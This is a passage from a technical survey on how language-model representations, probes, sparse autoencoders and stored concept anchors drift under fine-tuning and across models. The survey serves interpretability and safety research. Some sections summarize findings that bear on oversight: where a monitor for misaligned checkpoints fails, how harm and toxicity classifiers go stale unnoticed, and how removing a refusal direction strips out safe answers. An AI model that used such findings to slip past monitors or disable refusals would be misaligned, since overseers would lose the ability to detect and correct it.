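Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four data sets, using three seeds for each combination. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance in the 48 resulting drifts. Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The trait directions overlap, which could make one axis look more dominant than it is. After the researchers corrected for this overlap, one axis still explained 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

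Harmless training moved models along the same axis. In Llama and Gemma, drift from ordinary math problems had practically the same direction as drift from bad medical advice, differing only in size. The size of the drift isn't a reliable sign of danger either. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with safe ones. Drift from the safe answers was 72% as large as drift from the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. Yet the models trained on safe answers gave misaligned responses at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers.

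Two other Llama runs drifted by nearly the same amount along the main axis, but one gave misaligned responses 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The runs did differ in the full set of seven numbers. On new data sets, a monitor that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints, while one that used all seven numbers missed 1.8%. The smaller, less shared part of the drift evidently contains much of the information about behavior.

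However, the monitor needs careful calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA runs and then applied it to full fine-tuning, it missed more than 21% of dangerous checkpoints. Drift levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning, compared with roughly 60 under LoRA. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

The amount of shared drift is a problem for stored anchors even if the training was harmless. In the two Llama runs, the drift along the main axis was about 0.49 times the original length of the average activation. Because the seven directions overlap, the same movement can count more than once, which inflates the total by a factor of at most $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. The average activation must therefore have moved by at least 0.19 times its original length. If the activations for pets moved with it, a raw "pet" anchor stored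 before training would be off by the same amount. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean would correct for this. A similar problem arises when old probes apply a fixed threshold to shifted activations.

### When training reorders concepts

Fine-tuning can also change how concepts relate to one another, especially when the training data is about those relations. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini to rate how strongly people experience a concept through each of six senses and five kinds of bodily action. They used human ratings for 2,358 English words as training data and tested the model on 1,572 others.

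Each word's 11 ratings define a point in a space, so the distances between all pairs of words can be compared with those computed from human ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.192 before fine-tuning and 0.724 afterward.

These two correlations are enough to show that the model's own distances changed. If two lists correlate with a third at $a$ and $b$, their correlation with each other can be at most

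$$ab + \sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}$$

which is 0.82 here. The true figure could be much lower. Fine-tuning must therefore have rearranged the words in this space, not just shifted or rotated them together.

Wu and colleagues also ranked the words by how closely the model's ratings matched human ratings. The rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.047, so a word's accuracy in the original model did not predict its accuracy in the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning corrected the largest errors instead of improving all words equally. A near-zero correlation is consistent with this, but it would also arise if the remaining errors were mostly random.

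The form of the training data mattered as much as its subject. A model trained on Dutch ratings also improved on English words, with a correlation of 0.577 between its distances and the human ones. A third model, trained on multiple-choice questions about the senses, made much the same errors as the original when asked for ratings, and its word ranking correlated at 0.656 with the original's.

All these distances are calculated from the ratings in the model's answers, because GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public. Fine-tuning might have changed how the model turns activations into ratings without changing the activations themselves, so the study is only indirect evidence that the centers of the concepts moved relative to one another. It does show that a few thousand labeled words can greatly change how a model compares concepts it was never trained on. Fine-tuning on descriptions of robot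 dogs as companions could plausibly change how a model compares "pet", "dog" and "appliance".

### Fine-tuning that only rotates

Developers might try to prevent such rearrangements by training only a matrix $Q$ that rotates vectors without stretching them. They multiply a weight matrix $W_0$ by $Q$, whereas LoRA adds a correction to $W_0$. Whether this preserves the relations between centers depends on where the rotation is applied.

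With $W = QW_0$, the rotation acts on the output of the weights, so the distances between centers stay the same. The developers also know $Q$ exactly, so they can apply it to a stored anchor without estimating anything.

With $W = W_0Q$, the rotation acts on the input, and distances between outputs can change drastically. Suppose the center for dogs enters the layer at (1, 0) and the center for wolves at (−1, 0), and $W_0$ keeps the first coordinate but shrinks the second to a tenth. In the old model, the two centers leave the layer 2 units apart. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, the centers first move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and $W_0$ then shrinks them to (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). Although training only added a rotation, the centers are now 0.2 units apart.

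Language models usually add a layer's output to its input, so rotating the output can change the distances between concept centers. The sum changes from $x + W_0x$ to $x + QW_0x$, and only the second term rotates. In an extreme case, the layer's output equals its input and $Q$ is a half turn that reverses every vector. The sum then changes from $2x$ to $x - x = 0$ for every concept, and all the centers coincide. A small rotation changes the distances much less, but its effects can build up over dozens of layers. Developers would therefore still have to re-measure the distances between centers after this kind of fine-tuning.

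## Whether old probes and feature dictionaries still read an updated model

The angle between an old direction and a new one measures how far a representation has moved, but not whether a tool built on the old direction still works. Developers can test this by fitting a tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, on the old model and applying it unchanged to the new model's activations at the same layer. They then compare it with a second tool fitted on the new model. If both do badly, the new model probably no longer represents the property clearly. If only the old one does badly, the information is still there but has moved.

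A pair of stored anchors is itself a simple probe. With stored centers $c_1$ and $c_2$, the nearest-centroid rule assigns an activation $x$ to the first whenever

$$(c_1 - c_2) \cdot x > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert c_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert c_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

The left side is a position along a fixed direction, and the right side is a fixed threshold. A stored anchor can therefore fail either because the direction has become a poor one or because the activations have shifted relative to the threshold.

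### Harm probes on distilled and chat models

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran this test with probes that separate harmful from harmless requests. The study covers four base models and two successors of each: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here means fine-tuning each base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

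The probes were trained on the 450 prompts of XSTest, where harmless prompts contain the same alarming words as harmful ones (killing a Python process, killing a person). Tsatsos always tested them on kinds of prompts that were left out of training. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Figures in every column after the first are the base figure plus the reported difference, so they may be off by 0.001 because of rounding.

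| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | Refitted probe, distilled model | Old probe, chat model | Refitted probe, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.931 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

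The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and only 0.006 to 0.034 worse than refitted probes, even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Larger rotations did not come with larger drops in probe performance. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts, which Tsatsos built from unrelated labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How", so the rotation was not specific to harm.

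A direction can turn this far without making an old probe worse if training only adds a perpendicular part to the difference between the two groups, as in the ProCon example. The groups are then as far apart along the old direction as before. A refitted probe does better than the old one because it can also use the added part.

If both groups were round clouds of equal width, the old probe would keep a share of the available separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 82% to 86% for the distilled models. It actually kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions that don't affect the probe's score, but this is tentative because the data cover only four model families.

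The threshold held up less well than the ranking. Tsatsos also applied the probes to OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, at the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. AUROC doesn't reflect such a change because it depends only on the order of the scores. A choice between two stored anchors does depend on the threshold, so the AUROC results overstate how well that choice holds up.

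All the base models are from the Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 families, and all the distilled models come from one recipe. Tsatsos also looked at models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were too similar to the base model's to provide a test (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998).

### New texts can matter more than a new model

Changing the kind of text affected the probes' AUROC more than updating the model did. Moving the probes from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered it by 0.09 to 0.24 on the base models, while moving them to a successor model changed it by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

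*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using probes trained to tell whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Probes trained on newspaper articles and probes trained on chat messages each worked well on their own kind of text. But when Laubrock applied a newspaper probe to chat messages in Gemma 3 models, it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with a median result corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.37. The models had not been trained further between the two tests. The same features can indicate AI authorship in a newspaper article and human authorship in a chat message.

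A "pet" anchor computed from encyclopedia articles might similarly be a poor match for pets mentioned in conversations with a household assistant. Developers who test an old anchor on a new model should therefore use the kind of text the system will process, and compare the results with the old model's results on the same text.

How much post-training changes a representation also depends on its position in the text. In three model families with published checkpoints from each stage of post-training, Laubrock measured a linear CKA of 0.97 to 0.999 between base and post-trained models at the tokens of the text to be judged, and 0.44 to 0.99 at the position where the answer forms. CKA is inflated with only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions, so the difference between positions is more informative than the values themselves. In Gemma 3, the representations of the text also changed noticeably.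 Even so, an anchor taken from the description of an animal is likely to last longer than one taken where the assistant starts its reply.

### Probes on models still in training

Tsatsos started from finished base models, but probes can fail much faster when a model is still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A fitted rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Full recovery also required stretching or shearing the space along about 16 to 64 dimensions, which an orthogonal Procrustes fit can't do.

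Some other probes stay accurate for longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes to predict a checkpoint's performance on benchmark tasks. One type of probe, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint. Similar probes for Apertus-8B scored 0.72 to 0.77 on later checkpoints. A second type, based on LoRA, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56. A task's difficulty depends partly on the task itself, so these probes may depend less on exact positions in the activation space than a concept probe does.

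Developers may be able to repair a failed probe without new labels. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 of the model's own activations. Developers could keep the texts that produced those activations, along with their weights, then run the texts through the updated model and take the same weighted sum of the new activations. This re-measures the probe's direction in the updated model, and the result doesn't depend on whether the activation space has rotated, stretched or shifted. Using this method, Leask and Al Moubayed found that such simple transformations partly explain some cases of poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models, and that the structure of the space changes less than other methods indicate.

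### Artificial drift and safety classifiers

A simulation gave a much worse result. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from the activations of Qwen models, scaled to length one. They simulated model updates by disturbing the activations of the test comments, without updating any model, and applied the classifier unchanged.

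Adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ to every coordinate lowered AUROC by less than 0.05. At about $\sigma = 0.02$, AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to roughly 0.5, which is chance level. This failure was hard to detect from the classifier's confidence, which dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73 on average and was above 0.8 for 72% of the wrong answers.

Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree. This is right if one adds a single vector of length 0.02. But independent noise in each of 896 coordinates adds up to a vector of length

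$$0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

which turns an activation by about 31 degrees. That is a large change, though within the range of real updates. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the activations for individual prompts had cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 with the originals, or turns of 16 to 38 degrees, and the old probes kept working.

The likely reason is that noise moves each example in its own random direction, while training tends to move similar examples together. Shared movement mostly preserves the order of the scores, which noise destroys. A centroid is affected more by shared movement, which displaces it by the movement's full length, whereas averaging 100 examples shrinks independent noise of length 0.60 to about 0.06.

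Sahoo and colleagues also added the same vector to every activation, and reported that AUROC was again near chance at the largest disturbance. This is puzzling, because such a shift adds the same amount to every score and should barely change their order, even after the activations are scaled back to length one. They caution that real updates may produce a different kind of drift. The safest conclusion is that developers can't tell from a classifier's confidence whether it has gone stale, and need labeled examples to check.

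### Feature dictionaries on chat models

Sparse autoencoders take far more computation to train than probes, so reusing them is more valuable. In 2024, researchers trained one on the base version of Mistral-7B and used it on the chat version. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much of the chat model's ability to predict text remained. According to Tsatsos, the base model's autoencoder preserved 98.85%, while one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. Transfer usually worked, but the autoencoder trained on the base version of an early Gemma model did badly on the chat version.

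Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Drift* that the small size of the changes fine-tuning makes to activations only partly explains why old dictionaries still work on the updated model. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on ordinary web text for six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variance the dictionaries failed to explain.

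Switching from web text to chat conversations raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. The change of text again mattered more than the change of model. Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, and the true gap may be wider because they were trained on only a quarter as much text.

To test whether the old dictionary worked only because the two models' activations were similar, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both models and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the old dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation had 0.3 to 0.7 times the error of using the base model's activation in its place. So the old features could still describe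 what was new in the chat model.

But the two models often activated different features. The dictionary uses 100 features for each token. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5, so the models shared only about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features. The paper calls this feature drift, meaning that the directions stay useful but become active on different inputs.

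Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma-2-2B to test whether these changes affect behavior. They ranked the old dictionary's features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, in the base model and in the chat model separately. Only five features were in the top 64 of both lists. They then combined each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

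The combination from the chat list had a cosine of only 0.51 with the real direction, but removing it from the chat model's activations still cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. Removing the combination from the base list left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

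The activations came from the last token of the chat format in one model and from a line break in the other, which may account for some of the difference between the lists. Still, an old dictionary can contain the right features for the new model even if the old list of which features matter is wrong.

An anchor expressed in features can change meaning when the model is updated. Developers might record that "pet" corresponds to ten particular features of the old model. After further training, those features could still help reconstruct activations, but some may now respond to robot vacuum cleaners, and a good reconstruction score would not reveal the change.

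### How activations can stay put while their codes change

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar split by comparing a model's activations on held-out examples before and after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on logical inference, math, safety and tool use, with at most 2,000 examples for each.

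The raw activations kept a cosine of at least 0.96 with the originals in every case. Chopra then passed both sets through an unchanged sparse autoencoder and compared the resulting codes, which list the strength of each feature. For logical inference with the largest dictionary, the codes had a cosine of 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. At layer 22, between the 400th and 2,000th training examples, the raw cosine fell from 0.971 to 0.960 and the cosine of the codes from 0.740 to 0.557.

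Both results can be true because the average activation, which all inputs share, inflates the raw cosine, as it does for centers. If this shared part makes up 90% of an activation's squared length and doesn't change, a raw cosine of 0.96 means that the rest has turned by 53 degrees. A sparse autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset before computing features, which removes some of the shared part and exposes this change.

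Thresholds add to the effect, because a feature in this kind of dictionary counts as zero until its strength passes a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.02 to 0.98 turns the feature off. Several features can also point in similar directions, so a small movement may replace one with another even though the activation means nearly the same thing. The cosine of the codes therefore tends to exaggerate changes in meaning that the raw cosine tends to understate.

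A raw cosine of 0.96 gives only limited assurance that a stored anchor still works. For unit-length centers, the half-gap rule then guarantees that the anchor stays nearest to its own concept only if the closest rival center is more than 0.57 from that concept's center.

### Matching clusters across post-training

Another option is to look for a model's concepts separately at each training stage and match them across stages. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Linear Concepts* for Tulu 3 8B, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning.

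The study grouped the activations of 100,000 tokens in each checkpoint into clusters, which could be curved. It then measured whether pairs of tokens that shared a cluster in one checkpoint also shared one in another, with a score of 1 meaning that the groupings agreed completely.

Scores for adjacent stages were high, with all comparisons above 0.8. Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest change, as in the Olmo harm study. The score isn't corrected for chance agreement, so 0.8 overstates how well the stages agree. But even the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints, which differ the least, scored only about 0.85 to 0.86 at most layers, so some of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise from clustering each checkpoint separately.

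Agreement dropped between layers 14 and 15 and stayed low until about layer 22. When Specht and colleagues matched individual clusters before and after DPO, the pairs at layer 14 mostly made sense. At layer 15, more clusters had no match, and some of the best matches were plainly wrong, such as one that paired the beginnings of names with equality signs. As with CKA, the overall score can be high even when a particular concept has been lost, and automatic matching could pair a "pet" cluster with something unrelated.

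### What an old probe predicts about new learning

An old probe can also indicate what a model will learn next. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned a model on some places with their labels, without explaining the rule, and tested it on others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also output "crab" for Munich.

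Across 70 relations, success on the new places correlated with how accurately a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This correlation ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across 11 models. How well the model could state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The correlation with probe accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model stated the facts, the number of answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were.

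The old probe also helped predict mistakes. In 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, the wrong answer was among the probe's top three answers for that place, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among places. The original model's top three answers included the wrong answer in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

Nobody applied the old probe to the new activations, so this doesn't test transfer. But it suggests that a model generalizes from fine-tuning according to distinctions it already represents. If an assistant's activations hardly separate robot dogs from living ones, it may well apply a rule taught with living dogs to robot dogs too. Developers could check for this weak separation before they train.

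### Directions that change with the persona

A direction sometimes holds up better under further training than under a change of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and finds that they remain informative across pretraining checkpoints and post-training stages.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* keeps the model fixed and changes only the persona it is told to play. Researchers usually compute a trait direction while the model acts as its default assistant. When the study recomputed the directions under other personas, the direction for a trait such as assertiveness varied with the persona. These differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and what steering did. A probe built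 for the default assistant may therefore become less reliable when the model plays another persona.

Freezing the network would not help, because the weights are the same throughout. Re-measuring the anchor doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because the saved examples give a different center if the prompt around them sets up a different persona. To compare a "pet" center between two checkpoints, developers have to hold the persona fixed, and they should also measure how far the center moves between personas within each checkpoint. If that distance is larger than the margin between living and robot pets, the choice between them could depend on which character the assistant is playing.

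## Whether separately trained models arrange concepts alike

Developers sometimes replace a model instead of training it further. The new model starts from new random weights, often with a different design and different data. An anchor stored in the old model is useless in the new one because the two models' coordinates don't share an origin or axes.

If separately trained models arranged concepts alike, a prototype's position among other concepts would depend less on which model learned it. Developers could check whether "pet" also lies among living animals in other models, and a disagreement would suggest a fault in one of them. If they had lost the old model, they could use another to recover which concepts "pet" used to lie near.

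### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions are like shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent that world in the same way. Huh and colleagues expect this partly because fewer arrangements of concepts work for many tasks than for a few, and partly because larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best one.

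They measure agreement by nearest-neighbor overlap. For each of $n$ items, find the set $N_k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest neighbors in each model, then average the share of neighbors that the two models have in common:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Researchers compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

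Suppose model A places wolf at 0 on a line, dog at 1, robot dog at 5 and vacuum cleaner at 6. Model B differs only in placing dog at 3. With $k = 1$, dog's nearest neighbor is wolf in model A and robot dog in model B. The other three items keep their neighbors, so the overlap is 3/4. Wolf is three times as far from dog in model B, but its score is unaffected because dog is still its nearest neighbor.

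Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models.

The overlap was small, though. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 on these images between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, with $k = 10$. On average, the two models shared about 1.35 of each item's 10 neighbors, while unrelated models would share about 0.1 of the 10.

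### Similarity that arises by chance

Larger models can score as more similar even if they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. One cause is width, the number of entries in each activation. CKA, which compares all the similarities between items, is above zero even for unrelated activations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its expected value when the items of one model are paired at random with those of the other:

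$$\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{n-1}$$

Here $p$ is a model's participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions over which its activations spread. With 1,024 items, the expected score is 0.10 if $p$ is 100 for both models and 0.49 if it is 500. The chance level of neighbor overlap is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. With more comparisons, the highest score tends to be higher even if every score is due to chance.

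Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle at every layer. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold $\tau$ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

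$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a CKA of 0.45 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. The more capable models therefore agreed better on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

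The permutation test doesn't remove every misleading similarity. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Untrained networks of similar design respond alike to texts that share words, and shuffling the texts destroys this similarity along with any that comes from training. Researchers therefore also need to measure the similarity between untrained models to tell how much comes from training.

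### Structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the permutation study compared measures that differ in two ways. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the results differed.

To separate the two, they added a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all $n$ items, and it always has $n - 1$ links. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. In the wolf and dog example, both trees link wolf to dog, dog to robot dog, and robot dog to vacuum cleaner, so the tree overlap is 1 although the neighbor overlap is 0.75.

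On the same kind of data, again with 204 model pairs, tree overlap was above chance for every pair and generally rose with model capacity. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbor or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau_d}\right)$$

The lengths $d_A$ and $d_B$ are relative to each model's typical large distance. A smaller tolerance $\tau_d$ requires closer agreement. The table shows how much of the unweighted score remained.

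| Tolerance | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbor overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Local and global agreement fell almost equally fast, and the advantage of more capable models shrank as the tolerance became stricter. You et al. conclude that models converge on the relations between items at both scales, but much less on distances.

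The percentages also give a rough estimate of the disagreement. If the mismatches followed an exponential distribution with an average log ratio of 0.16, meaning that distances differ by about 17%, then 86%, 38% and 6% of the score would remain, close to the measured values for neighbors. This estimate is optimistic because it covers only items that are neighbors in both models, at the best-matching layers. A 17% difference is harmless if living pets are twice as close to an anchor as robot pets, but it could decide the outcome if living pets are only 10% closer.

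Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees capture much global structure. A minimum spanning tree must link each item to its nearest neighbor, because otherwise replacing a longer link at that item with the missing one would shorten the tree. About 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models were these nearest-neighbor links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with $k = 1$, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between the tree and neighbor scores. The models also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but this overlap had no established trend with size.

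Shi and colleagues also dispute that the correction disproves global convergence. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers with the highest real score. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the small pair now ranks higher. In the LLaMA family, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the CKA trend kept its sign. It is therefore still an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

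Models can disagree on distances even if they have learned the same relations. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which two models learn from the same pairs of related items but with different training objectives. With enough data, a squared distance of $D$ in the first model becomes

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the second, where $t$ is a constant of the set-up. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The larger is still larger, but it is now 2.2 times the smaller instead of 4 times. Every item keeps its neighbors, and more data doesn't make the distances agree.

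### Agreement on broad categories

Neighbor agreement also depends on how similar the neighbors are to the item. In a collection of 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbors make up the nearest 1% and may be only loosely related to it. Koepke and colleagues therefore searched for neighbors in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap between DINOv2's and OpenLLaMA's neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for $k = 10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for $k = 1$.

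For example, with a large collection, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of neighbors don't overlap. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbors, $k$, at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap stayed stable. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to ten neighbors covering shorter distances in a larger collection.

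Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions eliminated this difference, and the advantage of stronger language models levelled off among recent models.

Image and text models agree least on distinctions within a category, such as the one between living and robot pets, so a vision model would be a poor check on how a language model divides "pet". Another language model may be a better check, since agreement between models of the same medium stayed stable as the collection grew. But two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

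### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for why neighbors agree better than distances. They describe the activation for an item $x$ as a sum of attribute directions plus noise:

$$f(x) = A\,(z \odot m) + \eta$$

The vector $z$ contains a 1 for each attribute the item has and a 0 for each it lacks, and is the same for every model. The weights $m$, the directions in the columns of $A$ and the noise $\eta$ differ between models. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the similarity of two items is roughly the sum of the products of their weights over the attributes they share.

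Suppose dogs and cats are animals and companions, robot dogs are machines and companions, and wolves are wild animals. One model gives "companion" a weight of 0.8 and "animal" 0.6, and its other weights give every item's vector a length of one. Dog then has a similarity of 1 with cat, 0.64 with robot dog and 0.36 with wolf. A second model swaps the two weights. Cat is still the most similar to dog, but wolf now has a similarity of 0.64 and robot dog 0.36.

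Items that share many attributes are thus close together in any good model, but when several items share equally many attributes with a given item, their order of closeness to it depends on the model's weights. A concept split can easily produce such ties, because robot pets keep some attributes of a pet and lose others.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the account on 30 sets of activations from text, image and combined models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each set, and the resulting features usually had a higher neighbor overlap than the original activations, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's mean activation raised the overlap for every pair of models, as expected if models share attributes but each adds its own constant offset.

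They also found that models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The overlap fell as words became rarer, roughly in line with the growth of sampling error, which is proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency. By that rule, a word 100 times rarer has 10 times the noise. "Robot pet" is much rarer than "dog", so its position probably varies more between models. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters, much smaller than current frontier models.

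### Variation across random seeds

Sparse autoencoders could provide a common list of concepts if separate training runs found the same features, but they usually don't. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in one dictionary were shared across seeds, and they saw the same problem at several layers of three language models. TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, depended more on the seed than an older design that penalizes the total strength of all features.

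In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms.

In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues showed that unstable features can still reflect reproducible structure. Two runs may learn the same plane in activation space but represent it with different axes. If one run uses two perpendicular axes and the other turns both by 45 degrees, no axis in one run has a cosine above 0.71 with an axis in the other, although both pairs span the plane. Matching features one by one would miss this agreement, which comparing the planes would reveal.

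While these studies changed the dictionary's seed, McCann changed the model's, using nine copies of Pythia-70m with the same design. The rotation that best matched one copy to another was about 32 from the identity matrix, as far as a random rotation. For the two checkpoints of a single run, the distance was 16.81. With the rotation between copies applied, a dictionary explained almost as much variance in another copy as in its own, with a difference of at most 0.025.

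Concept directions transferred less well. Difference-in-means directions that McCann took from one Pythia copy had the opposite of the intended effect when used to steer another. Developers who recover a prototype from another model should therefore test it on examples, even if the rotation fits well.

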